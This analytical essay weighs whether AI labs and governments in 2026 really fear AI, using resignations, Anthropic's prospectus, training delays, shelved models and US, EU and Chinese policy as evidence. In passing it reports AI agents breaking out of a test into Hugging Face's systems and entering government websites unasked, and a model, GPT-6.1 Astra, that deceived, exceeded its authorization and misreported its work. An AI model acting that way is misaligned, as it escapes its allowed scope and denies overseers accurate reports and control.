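Most reporters found the filing startlingly frank, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and thinks it may well kill everyone, found it evasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as routine. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and so played the danger down "quite a lot".

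Both reactions seem fair. The filing is more alarming than other companies' filings and less alarming than what Anthropic's own staff say.

If Mowshowitz is right, this is a problem for the simple version of the hype argument. A company that used fear to impress investors would have good reason to put its most frightening language in the document it wrote for them. Anthropic seems instead to have expected that too much talk of extinction would lower its share price. A defender of the hype argument could reply that the fear is meant for journalists and lawmakers and the reassurance for investors, but would then have to give up step 2.

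The warning did not seem to put investors off. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. The shares might have sold for even more without the warning, but by then anyone interested in Anthropic had probably heard that its staff feared human extinction.

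Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, fears that process more than anything else. This contrast shows that even a frank warning commits a company to very little. It doesn't show that Anthropic is insincere, because a company can fear what it is building.

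### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and his first post had 169 million views within five days. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

His departure cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and that Coxon left after four. He also left the AI industry, where researchers with his experience earn very high salaries. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused OpenAI of recklessness too.

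If Coxon had wanted only attention, he could have waited two months, collected the shares and then published the same posts, though he would have risked missing the weeks before the share sale, when journalists were most interested. He may also hope for a career as a campaigner. Even so, few people would give up that much over a danger they didn't believe in. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar step in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticize it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them.

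Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was afraid, but weak evidence about anyone else, because the most frightened employees are the most likely to leave. He had spent only a few months at Anthropic, working on model training rather than safety. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later.

### What Evan Hubinger risked

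Coxon was a newcomer, but several of his former colleagues agreed with him. Hubinger replied the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years and added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

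Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing" before the share sale. State of AI finds the marketing theory implausible, because no bank selling a company's shares would want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan. But that doesn't make the post a costly signal from Hubinger, because he kept his job and any fall in Anthropic's value would mostly have hurt other people.

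Hubinger's statement is more revealing than the risk he took in making it. The hype argument depends on the public believing that the labs can control what they build, since nobody wants to invest in a company that will destroy its own customers. A company can advertise itself well by saying that its technology is dangerous and that it knows how to handle it, but Hubinger said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to handle it.

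Two facts weaken this evidence a little. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, so customers had no reason to stop buying today's products. People who lead alignment teams also have a professional interest in alignment being hard and important. But Hubinger was already publishing research on how AI systems might deceive their developers in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so he probably chose the job because of his fear.

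### Can a company believe what its staff believe?

Hubinger wrote "we", but he was not speaking for Anthropic. Its spokesperson told City AM that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". The company's August risk report is also less alarming than his estimate. Webull reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Both can be right, because the rating covers current models and Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years.

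An outsider can attribute Hubinger's belief to Anthropic only if the people who decide what the company builds share that belief. Hubinger leads a research team and doesn't decide whether the company trains its next model. Amodei has far more say, and on September 13 he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog, paddo (2026) objects that saying this "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is true, so the remark is weak evidence on its own. But Amodei could easily have called Coxon's fears exaggerated, as most chief executives about to sell shares would have.

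Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Unlike Hubinger's estimate, his also covers disasters that most people would survive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on the methods behind modern AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. He left Google in 2023 and has no AI company to promote, which shows that people who understand the technology can hold such views without a commercial motive.

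Executives' private statements would be better evidence, since no customer is listening. According to paddo, Coxon wrote that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible but "express fear privately". An employee at a leading lab told Obsolete something similar about the founders of the major companies, and said their concern was "usually" genuine. These reports are secondhand, and the people giving them may be selective. But they come from someone who left the industry and someone still in it, and they make it more likely that Amodei means what he says.

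### Which warnings are the best evidence

The table ranks kinds of statement by how much more likely PD would be than P to make them, with the strongest evidence of fear first.

| Kind of statement | Example | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| A warning from someone who gives up money to make it | Coxon's resignation | An unafraid employee would keep the money. |
| An admission that the speaker's own company has no solution | Hubinger's post | It makes a poor advertisement, though he risked little. |
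| Fear expressed in private | Reports about lab executives | There is nobody to impress, but the reports are secondhand. |
| A warning from before the speaker had anything to sell | Altman in 2015 | It was probably sincere, but beliefs change. |
| A warning that asks for regulation | Amodei's call for disclosure laws | Most companies avoid regulation, but some rules hurt rivals more. |
| A general warning in public | Amodei's interviews | It may bring useful publicity, although most executives avoid it. |
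| A general warning in a prospectus | Anthropic's S-1 | The law rewards companies for including it. |

The prospectus ranks last as evidence of belief in danger because Amodei had already chosen to give the warning in interviews, which left Anthropic little choice but to repeat it to investors. A prospectus that listed extinction among its risk factors would rank higher if the company had never mentioned it before.

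The top two kinds of statement come from employees, who have the least power over what their companies build. These statements are strong evidence that some people inside the labs are afraid. The best test of whether the people in charge believe their own warnings is whether they give up any capability, speed or revenue because of the danger they describe.

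## AI companies that delay, withhold or offer to slow down

A company that believes AI is powerful expects to gain a great deal from being ahead, so it should expect to lose a great deal by holding back. If it also fears AI, it has a reason to accept that loss, because it can use the time to make its systems safer, a benefit that a company without that fear wouldn't value. Restraint is therefore the best candidate for an action that shows a company thinks AI is dangerous as well as powerful, provided that nothing else explains it.

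As with safety spending, P, the actor who thinks AI is powerful and safe, should care more about losing progress than losing sales. A lab that withholds a finished model from customers loses only sales, because its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. A lab that postpones training, or stops its researchers from using a new model, slows its own progress.

### The first Claude

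Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research and did not want to speed up AI progress. In its study of costly signals, CSET classified the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited.

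Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which in hindsight was a huge loss. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch. But nobody knew in 2022 that chatbots would sell so well, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did. It was also a young company with few staff and little compute, and it might have struggled to serve millions of people.

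Anthropic delayed releasing Claude until a competitor's similar product, ChatGPT, was already out, when releasing Claude would no longer do much to speed up a race. ChatGPT's success did not make Claude any safer, so if Anthropic had thought Claude itself was dangerous, it would still have had a reason to withhold it. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders feared a race, but weak evidence that they feared the model.

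It also earned them some good publicity. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman reportedly complained to her that the study made OpenAI look bad by comparison. Labs evidently value a reputation for restraint, so P has a reason to seek one.

### Mythos, withheld from customers but not from staff

By March 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected outside organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in important software. They found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and a criminal with the same model could have found many of them too.

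Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that Fable 5's safeguards pass sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic gave up about three months of sales to the general public. Fear of misuse is the obvious explanation, but a company that thought AI was safe in the long run might also have waited. It could face lawsuits for selling a tool that exposes thousands of unrepaired flaws, and if it was short of chips, it might prefer to run an expensive model for a few large customers.

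Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview to speed up its own research while most of its competitors' researchers could not use it at all. In March it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Withholding the model on these terms would be an easy sacrifice for P. A lab that mainly feared losing control would have worried at least as much about what the model might do inside the company. The limited release is good evidence that Anthropic feared misuse, but we can learn very little from it about whether Anthropic feared losing control.

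### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

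Meanwhile OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, meaning roughly that Astra might be able to break into many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that rules OpenAI first published in 2023 required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This was the more informative kind of promise because it depended on how capable a model was. OpenAI kept the promise for a few weeks, then judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra in September. But OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were enough, and it was already rewriting the rules.

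Anthropic had similarly promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards may have been better than OpenAI's, but OpenAI stopped training that summer even though Anthropic's leaders give more alarming warnings.

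There are other explanations for OpenAI's pause:

- Any company whose software had just broken into another company would want to repair the problem before it happened again, if only to avoid lawsuits.
- Several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the pause partly reflects what the staff feared.
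- The government might have wanted a delay. In June it had asked OpenAI to release an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in stages (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). But a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra.

OpenAI probably paused mostly because it needed to make repairs, much as an airline grounds its planes after a crash to prevent another. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI feared its current models would act without authorization, but weaker evidence that it feared a catastrophe from later ones.

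### The model OpenAI never released

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

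OpenAI made only a limited sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). Customers therefore waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

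It is also hard to say whether OpenAI was holding back a dangerous model or a faulty product, because the same fault could make it both. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a small example of what people who worry about losing control fear, and no bank or hospital wants to buy one. P would withhold the model if it expected customers to dislike it. The decision is evidence of fear only if customers would have preferred GPT-6.1 to the older model despite its faults, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have.

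Limited compute may have been another reason. Earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that can't serve everyone who wants its current model loses less by delaying the next one. OpenAI also had to consider liability, since one of its models had recently got into Australia's health system database.

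Publicity is a less convincing explanation, because a company looking for credit would more likely have announced the delay itself. Instead, the news came out through *The Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI then confirmed it shortly before its developer conference, where it usually shows off new products. The timing was still convenient. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) points out that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day.

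The decision seems to be modest evidence that OpenAI is afraid of what its models might do, though a careful software company without that fear could have made the same choice.

### What Anthropic postponed

In November 2026 Anthropic began slowing its own progress. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He also disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

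Anthropic gives up very little by waiting 14 days, because its researchers can presumably still use the previous model during that time. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, Anthropic loses 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of work. It loses even less if it would have spent part of the wait testing the model anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström earlier compared Amodei's ideas to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

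The six-week delay is more serious. Anthropic says the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a lab that falls six weeks behind has models that can complete tasks only about 79% as long as they otherwise could. That is a real handicap for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor.

But only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have started. Companies often postpone projects for technical reasons, and Anthropic could use the spare chips to serve paying customers in the meantime. Parekh reports that the share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, so investors don't seem to have expected the announcement to hurt the company. They may have thought the delay was short, or that a more careful Anthropic was less likely to get into trouble. Amodei couldn't have been sure investors would react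 this way, so the rise doesn't prove that he expected the delay to cost nothing.

| Case | What the lab gave up | For how long | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | The chance to launch the first popular chatbot | Most of a year | A small company with little compute |
| Mythos Preview | Sales to the public, but not its own use | About three months | Liability and the cost of running the model |
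| OpenAI's August pause | Training time | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The need to repair a security failure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | Two to seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 | A faulty product and scarce compute |
| Anthropic's next model | An earlier start to training | At least six weeks | Technical delays or a better use for the chips |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using each new model to improve the next | 14 days per model | Publicity |

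The delays to training are the best evidence of fear in the table, because they slowed the labs' own progress. Anthropic's delay is more revealing in one respect, because no accident of its own had just forced it to stop. OpenAI's is easier to believe, because outsiders can see what prompted it. Both lasted weeks, so they are weaker evidence than the unilateral delay in the earlier example, which involved a major sacrifice and which P would almost never choose.

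### Offers that depend on other people

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so they gave up little by signing. Employees of competing companies signed it, which makes it hard to dismiss as one company's marketing. The signatories include people with a large say in what their companies build, such as Amodei, Jared Kaplan (Anthropic's chief science officer), and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", though OpenAI briefly stopped some of its training a few weeks later.

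Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building better AI, and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of similarly misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet.

Anthropic can carry out some of Amodei's proposals alone. It has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and in November it added the 14-day wait and the training delay. His other proposals require labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. Amodei says the agreement among labs would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. So far the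 United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents but have not set a limit on the pace of progress.

On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after developers show that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open where the limit should be and how a lab would pass the first safety check.

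OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 10 equally likely next words, so lower is better. Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI itself says this kind of training can teach models to earn rewards without achieving what their developers wanted, so a badly chosen limit might make AI less safe.

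### What a conditional offer is worth

A lab that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing when the others refuse. Suppose a lab that doesn't fear AI would lose $20 billion in a joint slowdown, but could gain $1 billion worth of goodwill from regulators and recruits by offering one. It profits from the offer as long as the chance that its rivals accept is below 5%. A lab that fears AI would be glad if they accepted, so it makes the offer whatever the odds. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from an offer that rivals are very unlikely to accept, because both labs would make it, but only the lab that fears AI would make an offer that rivals are likely to accept.

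A lab in the lead may even want the slowdown for commercial reasons, because it could keep rivals from catching up. Anthropic was in the lead in November, when Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give labs more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". When he proposed stricter rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics were likely to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The same offer would be more revealing from a lab in fifth place, because that lab would be giving up its chance to catch up.

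In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It argues that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads without giving society much more time. If that is right, a lab that fears AI has good reason to offer a joint slowdown but refuse to pause alone. A conditional offer is therefore weak evidence that a lab fears AI, and the condition doesn't count against that.

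### What would make an offer more convincing

An offer is more convincing if others can check whether the lab keeps it. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. It also points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. By this standard, the employees' statement is only a request for better tools, and OpenAI's proposal is still missing its main number. Anthropic's 14-day wait is specific enough for evaluators working inside the company to check. Amodei writes in his second essay that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop", but nobody could check that promise, and P would willingly make it too.

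Proposing terms that would hurt your own company is also good evidence of sincerity. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to improve the next one. That would probably hurt Anthropic more than most labs, because Claude writes over 80% of the new code the company adopts. If self-improvement would widen the leader's advantage, the leader also gives up the most by delaying it, so the proposal is harder to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's proposal can't be judged this way until it specifies a limit, because a limit far above OpenAI's current models would not hurt the company. Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as the measure may be entirely sincere, and will look more so if Anthropic suggests a different measure that would soon restrict its own models.

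Steps a lab takes before others agree are even stronger evidence, because the lab accepts the disadvantage even if its rivals refuse to follow. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. Anthropic could be doing as much as it feasibly can alone, or it could be making a token gesture to look sincere. If the wait grows while competitors do nothing, the first explanation is probably right.

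### What the same companies did in the same months

In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays about slowing AI down. In the same two weeks, Anthropic released its most capable public model so far, and both companies confidentially filed to sell shares. According to The Next Web, they also made offers to win over programmers. Anthropic raised its coding tool's usage limits by 50% for paying subscribers, and OpenAI gave business customers two free months of its coding tool. In September, the month Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, OpenAI released three new models.

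The less charitable of two readings in The Next Web is that the filings and launches show the companies' real commitments, while the essays protect their reputations if something goes wrong. But a company that fears AI and thinks its rivals are more reckless still needs money, customers and good models to have any influence over what happens. Amodei says his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", works better for a company in the lead, but a company that simply wanted to lead would say the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also means racing toward superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He thinks Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing against its own interests and sometimes hasn't.

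Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI is harder to reconcile with its warnings than the share sale is. In September Amodei wrote that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", yet his company relies on it every day. A lab that feared this process most should cut back on it first. The 14-day wait targets this process, which counts in Anthropic's favor, but is so short that it barely interrupts the work.

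This is consistent with believing in danger, because the length of a delay, like the size of a safety budget, depends on how much good the lab thinks it would do. Suppose a lab's leaders believe that a six-week delay across the industry would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that the same delay at their lab alone would cut it by 0.1 points. They should be willing to give up ten times as much for the joint delay as for their own. They might delay alone for six weeks but refuse to do so for six months, while sincerely asking everyone to stop for a year. The two companies' choices show roughly what each will give up to slow down alone, which is a few weeks of training.

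If a lab's rivals accepted a slowdown that everyone could check and the lab carried on anyway, its behavior would count heavily against its warnings. No lab has faced that choice yet, because nobody has finished designing such a slowdown.

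## Governments that limit their own AI

A lab that slows down alone may simply hand its lead to a competitor. A government can order every lab in the country to slow down together, so it faces that problem only with foreign labs. If it fears nothing but a rival's lead, it should hold the rival back and leave its own labs free. If it also fears the technology, it has reason to do four other things:

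- limit what its own developers build or release
- share safety information with its rival, since a disaster there could spread
- prepare for loss of control at home
- accept limits that bind both countries

In 2026 the US government began to limit American labs, mainly because it was worried about hacking. China's government wrote more openly about losing control of AI but kept building it. Neither government has announced a limit on its own AI that the other could check.

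### Washington's voluntary program

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21, 2026, then called it off. He didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). On June 2 he signed a milder version. An earlier draft had asked labs for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, but Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed order asks for only a month.

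The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough for the order to cover. A lab with such a model may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

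These terms fit a fear of misuse better than a fear of losing control. The order would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was bad at hacking. It also lets a lab train any model and use it internally indefinitely, although an uncontrollable model could do harm before anyone outside the lab had heard of it.

The program soon became less voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Before the department lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organizations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

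OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls the program involuntary licensing in practice. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but still hadn't published it by mid-October.

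The government may also be restricting AI in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the secrecy makes these restrictions better evidence of real concern, because officials can't be imposing them for publicity. But secrecy also makes it easier to punish a company for political reasons. Political motives may explain some of the administration's treatment of Anthropic, but they explain the limits on OpenAI less convincingly, because OpenAI was on better terms with the government.

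### Rogue agents and the September accord

By late September, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. This was closer to a loss of control than a jailbreak is, because nobody had asked the agents to break into government websites.

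Trump responded with an agreement that nobody can enforce. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep them from hacking, and accept independent audits. A committee of each company's board would review its progress. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the companies don't have to report to any public authority.

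The government used legal force when it feared that people would misuse a model, but accepted promises after models had acted on their own. This suggests that officials take misuse more seriously than loss of control, though they may instead have used force only where they thought persuasion had failed. OpenAI had already paused some training and tightened its security, whereas a White House official claimed that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate before resorting to export controls.

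Five days after the accord, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's safety work almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. The group may therefore do more about safety than its stated purpose suggests.

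The administration has also opposed limits that others want to impose. In 2025 California required frontier labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. A president who held that view but feared losing control of AI could ask Congress for one national rule. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation too. This is fairly strong evidence that he either doesn't fear losing control of AI or thinks the companies can handle the problem themselves.

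### The request to pause code-breaking research

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). VandeHei adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputes the reports of a pause.

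The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though not in newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

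If the NSA did ask America's leading labs to give up a capability, it mainly feared a rival's lead, along with some misuse by criminals. A government afraid of AI itself might make the same request, but most of the NSA's worry would go away if the United States were the only country with the technology. One of the agency's jobs is to read foreign messages, so it would benefit from being the only one able to break their encryption. A small team working with the agency would let the United States keep that ability to itself. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the research.

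The NSA also tried to restrict cryptography research in the late 1970s. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, worried that academics would publish methods that helped foreign governments protect their messages, and he pressed for the agency to review papers before publication. The agency's 2026 request is therefore weak evidence of what it believes about AI, since it would probably have made a similar request if human mathematicians had found the weaknesses.

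Asking for a pause may not work for long either. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Two labs found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. The NSA seems to have prepared for this. VandeHei reports that the agency urged companies to upgrade their encryption sooner than even the labs had expected.

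### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The European Union has done more than Washington to write a fear of losing control of AI into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and harmful manipulation.

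Companies that violate these duties can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These systems are a separate category from the most capable general-purpose models.

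But most of the companies that bear the cost are American. A government can more easily be strict when foreign companies lose the profits, so the law is weaker evidence of fear than a similar American law would be. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Even so, the final Act also limits European developers, whether or not China or the United States limits theirs.

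The Act also exempts military and national security uses. EU lawmakers had little choice, because the EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of member states. The exemption is therefore weak evidence that European governments trust their own armies with AI.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the fall of 2026. The arrangements their governments announced committed them to much less than some of the leaders' remarks implied.

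| Item | How the public knows about it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | The US government announced both | Talking, and a way to raise incidents |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump described them after the talks | Nothing specific |
| AI "always under human control", November | China's account of the talks | A principle, with no test for whether anyone breaks it |
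| Human involvement in military decisions, November | A remark by Treasury Secretary Bessent | Nothing in writing |

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the most concrete item, the dialogue and incident channel. Suppose an American lab's agents got into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's got into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could keep them from retaliating. The channel therefore suggests that both governments take accidents seriously, but not that they expect a catastrophe. A government that thought AI was powerful and mostly safe would also want to avoid a war over a misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads after they set up a hotline in 1963, so agreeing to a channel doesn't imply that either government will limit its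 AI.

Sharing a safety method with a rival would be more revealing. In December 1962, a Pentagon official named John McNaughton described America's new warhead locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. A government that feared only Soviet strength had little reason to help the Soviets control their weapons. Washington and Beijing have not announced any comparable exchange about AI. American labs already publish much of their safety research, so Chinese engineers can read it without Washington's help. Washington could add secret information, such as the results of the NSA's hacking tests, but China might also learn from them how to build better hacking tools.

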